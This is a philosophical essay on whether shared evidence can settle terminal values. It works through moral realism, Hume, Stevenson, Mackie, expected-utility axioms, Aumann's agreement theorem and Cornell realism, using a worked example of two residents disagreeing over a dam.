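# Moral realism and subjective utility functions: can evidence settle terminal values?

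## Shared facts, terminal values and the missing Book of Morality

Metaethics is the study of what moral judgements are and whether anything makes them true. Much of it concerns moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and wants. Decision theorists give each agent a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number representing how strongly the agent prefers it, and then work out which action best serves those preferences. They have detailed rules for how beliefs should change in response to evidence, but the standard theory has no matching rule for the things an agent wants for their own sake. Whether there could be such a rule, and whether people who shared all their evidence would end up wanting the same things, depends partly on whether moral realism is true.

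A reader gave the sceptical answer in a comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Heading Toward Morality* (20 June 2008). Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, announced in the post that his long series of essays would turn to the word "should". The commenter expected good Bayesians, people who adjust their degrees of belief by the rules of probability, to agree on whether doing X will result in A, but saw no reason for them to agree on whether A is "terminally desirable". The commenter wrote, "Unlike facts, utility functions depend on agents." On this view, there is no "Book of Morality" in reality for people to reason about as they reason about the colour of the sky, and people who say "we should do X" are mostly talking about the utility they get from helping others.

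Some of these four claims could be true and others false. Nearly everyone, including realists, can accept that careful reasoners will tend to agree about causes. The claim that nothing brings them to agree about ends is about what reasoning can achieve, while the denial of a Book of Morality is about what exists, and either could be true without the other. A Book might exist that nobody can read, or people might agree about ends without one because evolution and upbringing made them alike. The remark about "we should" is about what a phrase means, and another reader objected that the moral "should" is not the instrumental one.

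The commenter did not apply the thesis consistently. They wrote that treating morality as if it were a fact can be a good idea in extreme cases: if almost everyone values human life terminally and one person does not, they will call that person a psychopath "and mistaken". But if utility functions simply differ between agents, the psychopath has an unusual one and has got nothing wrong. The word could be defended by letting the majority set the standard, or by reading "mistaken" as only strong condemnation. The commenter suggested neither, and the word most naturally implies an error of the kind the thesis rules out. The commenter was also uneasy about where values come from. They traced human values to a process "we see as outright evil", apparently natural selection, attributed their own liberal politics to a "birth lottery", and felt that values shouldn't depend on such an accident. This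 would have worried them less if they had thought of values as mere tastes.

### Anna, Ben and the dam

Yudkowsky had set out the distinction behind the comment a few months earlier, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants because of what it leads to. His example is a person whose sister has pneumonia. The person wants to give her penicillin and wants her to live, and English uses "want" for both. But if the person came to believe that penicillin would kill her, they would fight to keep it away from her and would still want her to live.

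His formal version needs only a list of possible actions, a list of possible outcomes, a utility for each outcome and the probability of each outcome given each action. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's utility times its probability given that action:

EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Probabilities and utilities are separate inputs, and beliefs about what causes what enter only through the probabilities. When those beliefs change, instrumental values change with them.

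Suppose a town must decide whether to dam its river. A flood is certain without the dam and possible with it. Two residents, Anna and Ben, start with different credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1) that the dam will prevent the flood. Anna's is 0.3 and Ben's is 0.7.

Engineers then report five findings. A finding's likelihood is its probability if a given hypothesis is true, and each of these findings is three times as likely if the dam will work as if it won't. The findings are also independent, which means that once you know whether the dam will work, learning one finding doesn't change the probability of another. Anna and Ben both follow the Bayesian rule of conditionalization, so after learning E, their new credence in a hypothesis H is their old credence in H given E. Each finding therefore multiplies their odds that the dam will work by 3, and all five multiply them by 243.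 Anna's odds rise from 3:7 to about 104:1, and Ben's rise from 7:3 to 567:1. Their credences are now about 0.99 and 0.998.

Anna and Ben both assign a utility of 0 to a flood with the river left alone, and both value preventing the flood at +10. The dam destroys the river whether or not it holds back the water, and Anna values that loss at −4 and Ben at −15. Both care about the river for its own sake, not for its fish or the tourists it attracts. If p is the credence that the dam will work, building it has an expected utility of 10p − 4 for Anna and 10p − 15 for Ben.

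| Findings so far | Anna's credence | Ben's credence | Dam's expected utility for Anna | Dam's expected utility for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | −1.0 | −8.0 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.88 | +1.6 | −6.3 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.98 | +5.2 | −5.2 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.998 | +5.9 | −5.0 |

Anna and Ben both oppose the dam at first, though they disagree about what it will do. After sharing evidence, they nearly agree about what it will do but disagree about whether to support it. Anna changes sides after a single finding, because she supports the dam at any credence above 0.4. Ben's threshold is 1.5, and no credence can exceed 1, so nothing the engineers could discover about the flood would change his mind.

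The example makes the claim that good reasoners agree about facts look stronger than it is. Anna and Ben converge because they accept the same likelihoods and neither started with a credence of 0 or 1. If Anna had suspected the engineers of taking bribes, she would not have considered the findings three times as likely on one hypothesis as on the other. Even with the same evidence and likelihoods, Ben's odds stay about 5.4 times Anna's however many findings come in, and their credences converge only because both approach 1.

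Ben's 15 and Anna's 4 show that Ben would rather keep the river and have the flood than lose the river and be certain of no flood, and that Anna has the opposite preference. They don't show that Ben loves the river nearly four times as much as Anna does, because each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit. The numbers also don't measure pleasure. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who insists that a mother helps her son only for the sake of her own happiness. When told that mothers sometimes die pushing their sons out of the way of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must have attached great importance to that decision. Yudkowsky calls this a type error, like giving a function the wrong kind of input. Outcomes have utility, while actions have expected utility. The mother values the outcome in which her son lives, whether or not anyone is there to feel good about it. Ben's 15 likewise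 applies to the loss of the river, even if he would never find out about it. The commenter's phrase "deriving utility" from an action makes it easy to confuse the number assigned to an outcome with a feeling of satisfaction.

Stipulating that these values are terminal is a bigger simplification. Outside examples, people are poor at telling which of their values are terminal. Someone who wants to ban guns to cut crime may need a moment to notice that less crime is itself only a means of protecting other things, such as lives and happiness. If Ben turned out to care about the river because he believed the town's fishing depended on it, evidence about fish could lower his 15, and the dispute would have been factual all along. Yudkowsky reads the American argument over gun control largely as a disagreement about consequences in which each side wrongly takes the other for sociopaths. He doubts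 that an argument about female circumcision is really about how best to serve a shared aim. He has no data for either reading, but the contrast is useful because either facts or ends can divide people over a policy, and the dispute itself doesn't show which.

### Hume on "is" and "ought"

David Hume described much the same division of labour in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* (1740), a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He argued that reason can influence conduct in only two ways. It can inform us that something we would want exists, or it can show us how to get something we already want. A man might wrongly take a distant fruit to be delicious, and then choose a bad way of reaching it. Hume recognised only these two kinds of error. Anna's early opposition to the dam was an error about means. On Hume's account, Ben is making neither kind of error at the end.

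Hume closes the same section with its best-known remark. He wrote that in every system of morality he had met, the author reasons for a while in the ordinary way about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought". Hume argued that "ought" expresses a new relation, so the author must explain how it "can be a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". In the dam case, "the dam will prevent the flood" does not imply "we ought to build the dam" without a premise about how much floods and rivers matter.

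Hume's argument is only about deduction, and evidence rarely works that way. The engineers' five findings did not entail that the dam would hold, but they still raised Anna's probability that it would from 0.3 to 0.99. Someone could accept that no "ought" follows logically from any number of "is" statements and still hope that some observations make one moral claim more probable than another.

Hume had a separate argument against that hope. He said that if you examine a wilful murder from every angle, you will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but you will not find the vice until you look inside yourself and notice a feeling of disapproval. He compared vice and virtue to sounds, colours, heat and cold, which he took to be perceptions in the mind and not qualities in objects. The 2008 comment contrasts morality with the colour of the sky, its standard case of a fact, whereas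 Hume groups colour and morality together. His comparison also leaves more room for agreement than the commenter did, since people whose eyes are alike agree about the sky, and people whose sentiments are alike might agree about murder. Whether human sentiments are alike enough is an empirical question that examining the murder cannot settle.

### Realism and its rivals

Philosophers have since sorted the possible positions more finely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, revised July 2026) divides them by whether moral claims purport to report facts and whether any of those claims are true. Realists answer yes to both. That leaves open whether the facts depend on us, so a companion entry, *Moral Anti-Realism*, separates minimal realism from robust realism, which adds that moral facts are objective. The commenter's Book of Morality stands for the robust version.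 Suppose Anna tells Ben, "It is wrong to let the town flood for the sake of a river."

| View | What Anna's sentence does | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Describes a moral fact | The fact itself, whatever anyone's attitudes |
| Subjectivism | Describes something that depends on attitudes | The attitudes of Anna, or of some group |
| Error theory | Tries to describe an objective moral fact | Nothing does; there are no such facts |
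| Expressivism | Expresses Anna's attitude or plan | The question does not arise in the ordinary way |

An error theorist thinks about morality as an atheist thinks about religion. The atheist holds that believers are trying to state truths about God, but that nothing in the world makes their statements true. Expressivism is a form of what the encyclopedia calls noncognitivism. In A. J. Ayer's early version, "stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. An obvious difficulty is that people use moral sentences like ordinary descriptive ones, as premises in arguments and after "if", where nobody is disapproving of anything.

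Subjectivism needs the most care, because it is not scepticism. A diamond's price depends on us in a way that its being made of carbon does not, yet anyone can look up the price. Similarly, it is a fact about Ben that he would give up flood protection to keep the river, and Anna can learn it by watching how he votes. "Utility functions depend on agents" is therefore compatible with knowing a lot about them. The commenter denied that there is a further fact about whether Ben is right to have the utility function he has. The commenter looks like a subjectivist about "we should", since the phrase is true or false depending on what "I" or "we" get utility from. But calling the psychopath "mistaken" fits subjectivism only if the majority's attitudes set the standard.

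One reader of the rerun of Yudkowsky's *Heading Toward Morality* did not find the denial natural, and held that ethics ought not to rest on the psychology that evolution happened to give our species. The reader argued that other thinking creatures might have come to value quite different things, so we need some criterion for choosing among values. The 2008 commenter also started from the accidental origin of our values, but concluded that no such criterion exists.

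### Existence, evidence and motivation

The phrase "Book of Morality" combines three questions: whether there are moral facts, whether evidence could reveal them, and whether knowing them would move anyone. Answering one does not answer the others. *Metaethics* (Sayre-McCord, 2007) describes the field as covering all three, including how we learn about moral facts "if there are any" and how values connect with human motivation.

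Moral realism does not guarantee that we can know the moral facts. If those facts are independent of what we think, we could all be wrong about them, and the *Moral Anti-Realism* entry finds a tension between wanting objective moral facts and wanting a guarantee that we can know them. For evidence to bear on a moral claim as the engineers' findings bore on the dam, some observation would have to be more probable if the claim were true than if it were false. Critics of realism such as J. L. Mackie and Gilbert Harman argue that no observation meets this condition, because our upbringing and culture would give us the same experiences and moral beliefs whatever the moral facts were. In Bayesian terms, every likelihood ratio would be 1, so Anna's odds would not change. Some realists reply that moral facts do explain what we observe. They argue, for example, that Hitler's depravity explains what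 he did, and that he would have acted differently without it. If they are right, some observations should shift a credence about right and wrong. The dispute is over whether "depravity" adds anything to a full psychological description of Hitler.

Motivation would remain a problem even if the realists won that argument. Hume wrote that "'tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it", and he demanded that anyone who believed in eternal laws of right and wrong show how those laws would motivate every rational mind. Philosophers today broadly agree that moral judgement and motivation are closely linked, but they dispute whether the link is necessary or only reliable. Suppose some discovery gave Ben a credence of 0.99 that no river is worth a flood. Conditionalization would change that credence but not the 15 in his utility function, which is not a credence. If Ben already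 wants to do whatever is truly worth doing, the discovery will influence him much as the engineers' findings influenced Anna. If he has no such desire, and moral beliefs cannot motivate people by themselves, he can accept the discovery and still vote to keep the river.

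## The case that terminal values belong to the agent

In the dam example, we assumed that nothing the engineers found could change how much Ben cares about the river. We still need an argument that real people have values like that and can hold them without making a mistake, and Hume gave the classic one.

### Reason and the passions

Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*, that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He divided reasoning into two kinds. The first, demonstration, concerns relations between ideas, as arithmetic does. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and without some such want the total would not motivate him. The second kind concerns causes and effects. If we are indifferent to both a cause and its effect, learning that one produces the other gives us no motive to act.

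Hume then argued that reason cannot oppose a passion. Only a contrary impulse can hold an impulse back, and if reason could supply one, it could also start an action unaided. He concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". In his view, when people describe a struggle between reason and passion, they are describing a struggle between two passions. Calm passions, such as kindness to children and the love of life, cause so little commotion that we mistake them for conclusions of reason.

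Hume's last argument is that a passion represents nothing, so it cannot conflict with the facts. His anger no more refers to something beyond itself than his being "more than five foot high" does. A passion can still involve either of his two kinds of error, about what exists or about the means to an end, but even then, strictly speaking, the judgement is at fault, not the passion. Hume accepted that it is therefore not unreasonable to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

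The comparison with height is poor because anger and wants do seem to be about things. People are usually angry at someone, and Ben wants the river to survive. But the argument doesn't need the comparison. If the river doesn't survive, Ben's belief that it would was false, while his want was not false, even though he is disappointed. This version of the argument still assumes that no single state of mind is both a want and a belief about what is worth wanting, which some of Hume's critics deny.

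### Two kinds of disagreement

In *Facts and Values*, the American philosopher Stevenson (1963) used a similar division to explain arguments about right and wrong. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, and they disagree in attitude when their attitudes cannot both be satisfied. In both cases, each person wants to challenge the other's view. Two people who dispute whether most voters favour a tax disagree in belief, even though their dispute is about other people's attitudes.

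The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* points out that this allows four combinations of agreement and disagreement. The engineers' findings moved Anna and Ben from agreeing only in attitude to agreeing only in belief.

Stevenson illustrated the distinction with a wage dispute. A union says it is only right that the workers should earn more, and the company disagrees. The two sides may also disagree about the cost of living and the company's profits, but their disagreement in attitude determines which facts are relevant and when the argument ends. If the company observes that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude. If the company comes to favor the higher wage, the union will stop pressing its point about living costs, even if the company still disputes it. If the two sides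 agree on every fact and still disagree about the wage, neither will feel that they have settled anything.

Evidence can therefore settle such a dispute only as far as shared beliefs produce shared attitudes. Stevenson thought they often do, but two people could share all their beliefs, make no error of reasoning, and still differ because of temperament, early training or social status. He refused to say how likely this was. He thought it useful to assume that science can settle every dispute about value, since the assumption keeps people looking for facts they have missed, but he found no good evidence that it is true. His claim that nobody can guarantee agreement about ends is more cautious, and easier to defend, than the 2008 commenter's claim that there is no reason to expect it.

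On this account, facts can change a terminal value without being evidence for it. Suppose Ben reads the diaries of families who lost children in an earlier flood. He learns nothing he would have disputed, but he comes to care more about preventing the next one. The diaries have changed his utility function. Someone who thinks values belong to the agent will say the diaries caused a new want, much as falling in love might, without making any claim about the worth of rivers more probable. A realist will say the diaries helped Ben see something. Both accounts describe the same change in Ben, so the example doesn't favor either one.

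Stevenson also rejected the view that "good" means "desired by me". If it did, Anna could call the dam good, Ben could deny it, and both would be right without contradicting each other. One can therefore hold that terminal values belong to the agent without accepting the commenter's account of what "we should" means.

### Mackie on relativity and queerness

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie went further than Stevenson and argued that there are no objective values. His argument from relativity starts from the fact that moral codes vary and disputes between them are hard to resolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's arguments for the moral error theory* describes his example of two cultures that disagree about monogamy. Mackie thought it much more likely that monogamy developed in one culture for ordinary historical reasons, and that its members came to approve of the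 way they already lived, than that only one of the cultures had good access to the moral facts about marriage.

This is an argument from evidence. If moral codes grow out of ways of life, we should expect them to vary with those ways of life. That variation is more surprising if the codes are perceptions of a single set of facts. So observations can be evidence about whether a Book of Morality exists, even if none are evidence about what it contains.

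Moral disagreement alone proves little, since people also disagree about cosmology. Mackie answered that scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate, which poorly explains disagreement about monogamy. His opponents reply that different codes often apply the same deeper principles to different circumstances, or that something other than the absence of moral facts explains the disagreement better. The first reply has some force, because cultures that differ over marriage usually also differ in wealth, inheritance and much else. Mackie needs disputes that would persist between people who shared the same beliefs and circumstances, and a survey of existing codes doesn't isolate those.

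J. L. Mackie's argument from queerness is that objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", and that we would need an equally strange faculty to detect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the second claim depends on the first, because only a strange property would require a strange way of knowing it.

The strangeness has to do with commands. "Go to bed now" usually depends on your wanting a decent night's sleep, but "Don't murder children" applies even to someone who wants to murder them. Mackie accepted that human practices such as chess and promising can create commands of this second sort. He even accepted that a stranger's suffering can give me a reason to help whatever I happen to want, but he thought that only an institution, a shared way of acting and speaking, makes this true. He did not believe that any requirement exists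 independently of every institution.

Mackie gave two illustrations of the values he was attacking. In Plato's philosophy, anyone who understands that something is good is moved to seek it. For Samuel Clarke, an eighteenth-century philosopher, a situation can itself make a certain action required. Suppose Ben opened the Book and read that no river is worth a flood. If Plato was right, Ben would now want the dam, whereas if Clarke was right, he would have a reason to want it but might ignore that reason. If Ben still didn't want the dam, that would therefore be evidence against Plato's sort of value but not against Clarke's. The encyclopedia suggests that Clarke's is the more charitable reading of what Mackie was attacking. On that reading, the argument will persuade only those who already find it harder to believe in reasons that hold whatever anyone wants than in reasons that depend on wants.

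Mackie called his view an error theory. Like error theorists, subjectivists in the narrow sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deny that there is a Book, but they hold that "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing". They therefore count Anna's sincere claim that it is wrong to let the town flood as true, because she does disapprove, while error theorists, as philosophers now use the term, count it as untrue however strongly she disapproves.

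Mackie's own view may lie somewhere between these. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, counted forty-six places in Mackie's chapter where he denies that there are objective values, and none where he denies that there are moral values. Mackie thought people build a claim to objectivity into their moral judgements, and he called that claim false. Berker concludes that Mackie believed in moral values and took them to depend on us. This would explain why Mackie defends a theory of right and wrong in the later chapters of his book, which would be odd if he thought nothing was right or wrong. Even on this reading, he differs from the narrow subjectivist, because he thought ordinary speakers mean to claim more than their own approval.

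### What the axioms leave open

Decision theorists reach a similar conclusion about Ben without discussing morality. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), studied preferences between lotteries, which give outcomes with known probabilities. Textbooks usually state their conditions as four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
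- Transitivity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, if the rest of the lottery is the same.

The theorem is that anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function U. U is unique only up to a positive linear transformation, so aU + b represents the same preferences for any positive a and any b.

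Continuity also lets us measure utilities. Anna and Ben agree that the best outcome is keeping the river with no flood, and the worst is losing the river and being flooded anyway. For any outcome in between, we can ask each of them to consider trading it for a gamble between the best and the worst. The lowest chance of the best outcome that they would accept is the outcome's utility for them, on a scale from 0 to 1.

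| Outcome | Anna, original scale | Anna, 0 to 1 | Ben, original scale | Ben, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River kept, no flood | +10 | 1 | +10 | 1 |
| River lost, no flood | +6 | 0.71 | −5 | 0.40 |
| River kept, flood | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.60 |
| River lost, flood | −4 | 0 | −15 | 0 |

Both residents satisfy all four axioms. Someone who would rather see the world destroyed than get a scratched finger could satisfy them too, because the axioms constrain how preferences relate to one another but not what they are for.

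Anna's and Ben's original credences of 0.3 and 0.7 average to 0.5, but their utilities have no natural average because each person's scale is arbitrary. If the dam is certain to work, building it raises Anna's utility by 6 on her original scale and lowers Ben's by 5 on his, so the total favours the dam by 1. Doubling all of Ben's numbers changes none of his preferences, but the dam then lowers his utility by 10, and the total favours the river by 4. Adding utilities across people requires a rate for converting one person's units into another's, which the axioms don't supply.

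In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage did not assume that probabilities were known. He began with preferences between acts, each of which yields a consequence in every possible state of the world. Under one of his postulates, the sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same consequence in some states, the choice between them should not depend on what that consequence is. Savage proved that preferences that satisfy all his postulates fit exactly one probability function, together with a utility function that is unique up to a positive linear transformation.

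Savage derives both beliefs and values from the agent's preferences, which is awkward for anyone who says that the world determines whether beliefs are correct while values belong to the agent. He also gets a single probability function only by assuming that a consequence is worth the same in every state. Without that assumption, we could attribute to Anna a higher probability of some state and smaller differences in utility between its possible consequences, and predict exactly the same choices. Savage's postulates also don't determine what Anna's initial credences should be. If beliefs and values differ in how far reasoning can correct them, the difference must lie in what happens when the agent gets new evidence.

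### What could count as evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by a ratio of likelihoods:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The engineers could put the last ratio at 3 for the hypothesis that the dam will work, because they know how sound and unsound dams behave under test. Now let H be the hypothesis that the river's survival is terminally good, and let the evidence be Ben's grief at a picture of a drained valley. Mackie and Harman's objection to moral observation applies here, because Ben's childhood beside the river seems to make his grief equally probable whether or not H is true. The ratio would then be 1.

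The English philosopher R. M. Hare imagined two worlds, one with objective values and one without, in which people care about exactly the same things, and concluded that there was no real difference between them. Mackie, in *Ethics*, replied that in only one of these worlds does something back up "the subjective concern which people have for things". He compared Hare's argument to the claim that a world of minds and ideas is no different from one that also contains material things, because people could have the same experiences in both. Mackie's reply shows that the question of objective values has a meaning, but observation cannot answer it if people in both worlds have the same experiences.

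A realist can supply the missing likelihoods by adding a premise, for example that people who know a thing well tend to approve of it if it is good. Approval from people who know rivers well would then be evidence that rivers are good. But that approval cannot establish the premise on its own, because someone who doubts the premise will expect the same approval whether or not rivers are good.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

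A theorem in Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) supports the expectation that good reasoners will agree about facts. It concerns two people with a common prior, meaning that they would have the same credences if neither had any private information. Each then learns something, possibly different, and conditionalizes on it. Suppose their new credences in some event become common knowledge, which means that each knows both credences, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Aumann proved that the two credences must then be equal, even if neither person knows what the other learned.

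The proof starts with M, the most specific event that is common knowledge between Anna and Ben. Anna's information divides M into cases she can tell apart. Her credence in the event they are judging must be the same in every case, or it would not be common knowledge. The prior probability of that event given M is a weighted average of her credences in those cases, so it equals her credence. By the same reasoning, it equals Ben's. Since they share a prior, this probability is the same for both, so their credences are equal.

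The theorem makes strong assumptions. It applies to Anna's 0.3 and Ben's 0.7 only if different information produced them. If the two residents started with different priors, they can know each other's credences exactly and still disagree.

The proof works for estimates of any quantity, such as the height of the next flood, because estimates average in the same way. If Anna and Ben had the same utility function as well as the same prior, they could not knowingly disagree about the dam's expected utility. But the +5.9 and −5.0 they reached after the fifth finding are estimates of different things. Anna's number measures how well the dam would serve her preferences, and Ben can accept it as accurate without changing his own number. We could extend Aumann's theorem to terminal values only by assuming that outcomes have a real worth which both people are estimating from a common prior, so the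 theorem can't show that such a worth exists.

### Do prior credences differ from values?

If Anna's starting credence came only from her temperament, it seems no less personal than Ben's love of the river. Bayesians usually answer that enough evidence makes the starting point irrelevant. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of this claim in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). If two people assign probability 0 to exactly the same events and conditionalize on the same endless stream of observations, each must be certain that their predictions about the rest of the stream will become arbitrarily close.

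The theorem puts no limit on how long convergence takes. A resident who began with odds of a million to one against the dam working would need thirteen of the engineers' findings to think it more likely than not to work, and one who began with a credence of 0 would never change it. The guarantee also holds only according to the agents' own probabilities, so it does not ensure that they converge on the truth. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that in problems with infinitely many unknowns, some natural-looking priors lead to the wrong answer no matter how much data is collected.

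The theorem also concerns predictions. If two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations, every likelihood ratio is 1, and odds of 3:7 and 7:3 never change. Some of these hypotheses are factual. Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world might have sprung into existence five minutes ago, complete with our memories of a longer past. No evidence counts against this. People agree in dismissing it because they all start out thinking it absurd, much as people might agree in condemning murder because they all start out hating it. The commenter was therefore right about dams, but evidence can't settle every factual disagreement. The distinction that matters is whether a claim affects what we observe.

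Values might still converge through social influence. Stevenson described how people in a community praise and blame one another until they hold more or less the same attitudes, while distant communities, which influence each other less, stay different. For example, Anna would accept a 0.29 chance of the best outcome in exchange for keeping the river and having the flood, and Ben would demand 0.60. If Anna moves a tenth of the way towards Ben's figure each time they meet, and Ben moves three-tenths of the way towards hers, they will end up agreeing on about 0.36. If they swap rates, so that Ben is the more stubborn one, they will agree on about 0.52. They converge in both cases, but where they end up depends on who is more stubborn, whereas when priors wash out it depends on the evidence.

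### Simplicity in place of evidence

Another commenter in the 2008 thread accepted that nothing is evidence for a system of values. They argued that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories, should apply to values as it does to models of reality, so with no evidence to justify complications, a proper system of values will tend to be simple. The commenter wanted an engineered intelligence to have much simpler terminal values than a human's, and thought those values should probably not mention human beings at all. They admitted that they did not find such derivations especially compelling, and that they were looking for an alternative to the values of most educated people, which they found offputting.

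Simplicity matters in science partly because every extra claim in a theory is another chance to be wrong. "The dam will hold and the turbines will work" cannot be more probable than "the dam will hold". But if values belong to the agent, a terminal value is not a claim, so someone who cares about rivers as well as people runs no extra risk of error. If values are instead hypotheses about what is really worth wanting, the preference for simplicity may apply to them. But they can then be right or wrong, so we would have to reconsider the reason for giving up on evidence.

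Occam's razor would also favor having no preferences at all. Scientists balance simplicity against fit with the data, but here there are no data. The simplest utility function gives every outcome the same number, and an agent who had it would have no reason to do anything. The commenter would need a reason not to choose that function. Simplicity also depends on the language of description. "Protect the river" is short in English and very long in the vocabulary of particle physics. In science, enough data can overcome a bias that comes from the choice of language, just as it can overcome a bad prior, but without evidence that bias would remain. People are free to want their values to be simple, but that desire is itself one of their values.

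Another comment in the thread argued that the origin of values can discredit them. In its example, a neurosurgeon's "wacky brother Billy" performs your operation, and you wake up with terminal values you would not have had if the surgeon had done it. The commenter thought that learning this would make you question those values. It would be sensible to question a belief for this reason, because a belief that Billy put there by accident is unlikely to be true. But if wants cannot be true or false, their accidental origin is a reason to give them up only if you want to avoid having accidental values. Many people do want to avoid this, as the first commenter's unease about the "birth lottery" suggests.

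### Mistakes that remain possible

Someone who thinks terminal values belong to the agent can still find many mistakes in people's preferences. The simplest come from false beliefs about means, as Anna's early opposition to the dam did. Preferences can also be inconsistent, which is not one of the two faults Hume allowed. Suppose Clara prefers a tunnel to a footbridge, a ferry to a tunnel, and a footbridge to a ferry. If she starts with the footbridge, she will pay a pound to exchange it for the tunnel, another to exchange the tunnel for the ferry, and a third to get the footbridge back, so she ends up where she started with three pounds less.

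Savage caught himself in a subtler inconsistency, in a problem devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $500,000 for certain to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. In each choice, both options share an 89 per cent chance of the same outcome, which is $500,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second. The choices are otherwise identical, so the two preferences together violate independence. Savage at first had both preferences, but he reversed the second after working through the conflict. Many people keep both and reject the axiom. Savage had to change one preference to satisfy the axiom, but reversing the first would have worked equally well.

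It is unclear why inconsistency should count as a mistake on this view. If Clara's preferences are a problem only because they cost her money she would like to keep, then her fault is a bad choice of means, and she can avoid it by refusing to trade. If her preferences are irrational whatever she wants, then at least one requirement doesn't depend on an agent's wants, and Mackie found such requirements hard to believe in. Either way, the psychopath whom the commenter called mistaken may have consistent preferences and true beliefs about how to satisfy them.

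People can also be wrong about what they want. Hume thought we know our calm desires "more by their effects" than by how they feel, so we can be mistaken about them. Suppose Ben is 80 per cent sure that he values the river for its own sake, and otherwise thinks he cares only about the town's fishing. The council then promises a fish farm that will replace every lost catch, and Ben finds that he no longer minds about the dam. Suppose this reaction had a probability of 0.1 if he valued the river itself and 0.9 if he cared only about the fishing. His odds fall from 4:1 to 4:9, and his credence from 0.80 to about 0.31. The promise of the fish farm has given Ben good evidence about whether he wants the river for its own sake, but none about whether rivers are worth wanting in that way.

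## The case that experience reveals moral facts

Ben's reaction to the fish farm was evidence about what he wants. Naturalist realists think we can also gather evidence about what is worth wanting. In their view, moral facts are part of the natural world, like facts about health, and people discover them by trying different ways of living and seeing how well they work. The American philosophers Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon, David Brink and Peter Railton developed the modern version of this view in the 1980s. Boyd and Sturgeon taught at Cornell University and Brink studied there, so their position is known as Cornell realism. Railton reached similar conclusions in a different way.

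### Goodness as a cluster

In *Science, Ethics and Observation* (2013), James Lenman calls Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) the classic manifesto of Cornell realism. Boyd starts with human needs. Some are physical or medical, and others probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and ideas, and physical recreation. He counts anything that satisfies an important need as a human good, and finding out which needs people have takes empirical research.

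Boyd then claims that these goods tend to occur together because, in moderation, each supports the others. Friends help each other through illness, for example, and healthy people have more energy for their friends. Boyd also lists social arrangements that strengthen these links, including mutual respect, political democracy, rules of courtesy and access to education. He calls the result a homeostatic cluster, after the processes that keep a body's temperature and chemistry in balance. For Boyd, moral goodness is this cluster of goods and the mechanisms that hold it together. A policy is good to the extent that it promotes the goods or strengthens the mechanisms.

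Health has the same structure. No single measurement defines it, and doctors have learned much about what it is by studying bodies rather than by thinking about the word. Health is also vague. If one person has a weak heart and another has bad lungs, there may be no fact about which is healthier, even if we know everything about both. Boyd therefore expects some moral questions to have no answer. The question about the dam could be one of them, if the dam would serve some human needs and interfere with others to a similar degree.

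This account depends on human goods supporting one another. They often do within one person's life, but the link between different people's goods is weaker. A slaveholder may have health, leisure, friends and a fine library because other people have none of these things. Boyd answers that equality and mutual respect help sustain the whole cluster of goods. This is a claim about how societies work, and it could be false. He accepts that risk and says that any plausible defence of naturalist realism needs similarly optimistic assumptions about human beings.

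### How "good" could refer to the cluster

Boyd uses a causal theory of reference to explain how "good" could refer to a homeostatic cluster that few people who use the word have ever thought about. On this theory, a word refers to whatever regulates its use so that what people say with it tends, over time, to become true of that thing. People can then refer to something while being badly wrong about it, as Newton's followers referred to mass even though they were mistaken about space and time. Most people may have been wrong to think that God's will defines goodness, but Boyd thinks they have still been referring to the cluster if human well-being has had enough influence on what they call good.

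Boyd considers an objection from debates about Marx, that the powerful often regulate moral language. In the sixteenth century, people spoke of the divine right of kings, and the well-being of kings seems to explain this better than the well-being of their subjects. Boyd agrees about where the doctrine came from, but argues that it could serve kings only because their subjects already connected rights with their own needs, just as a counterfeit coin is useful only where people accept real ones. This shows that human needs had some influence on moral language, but not that they had more than rank, custom or fear of God. Boyd's argument requires that they had enough influence to determine what moral words refer to.

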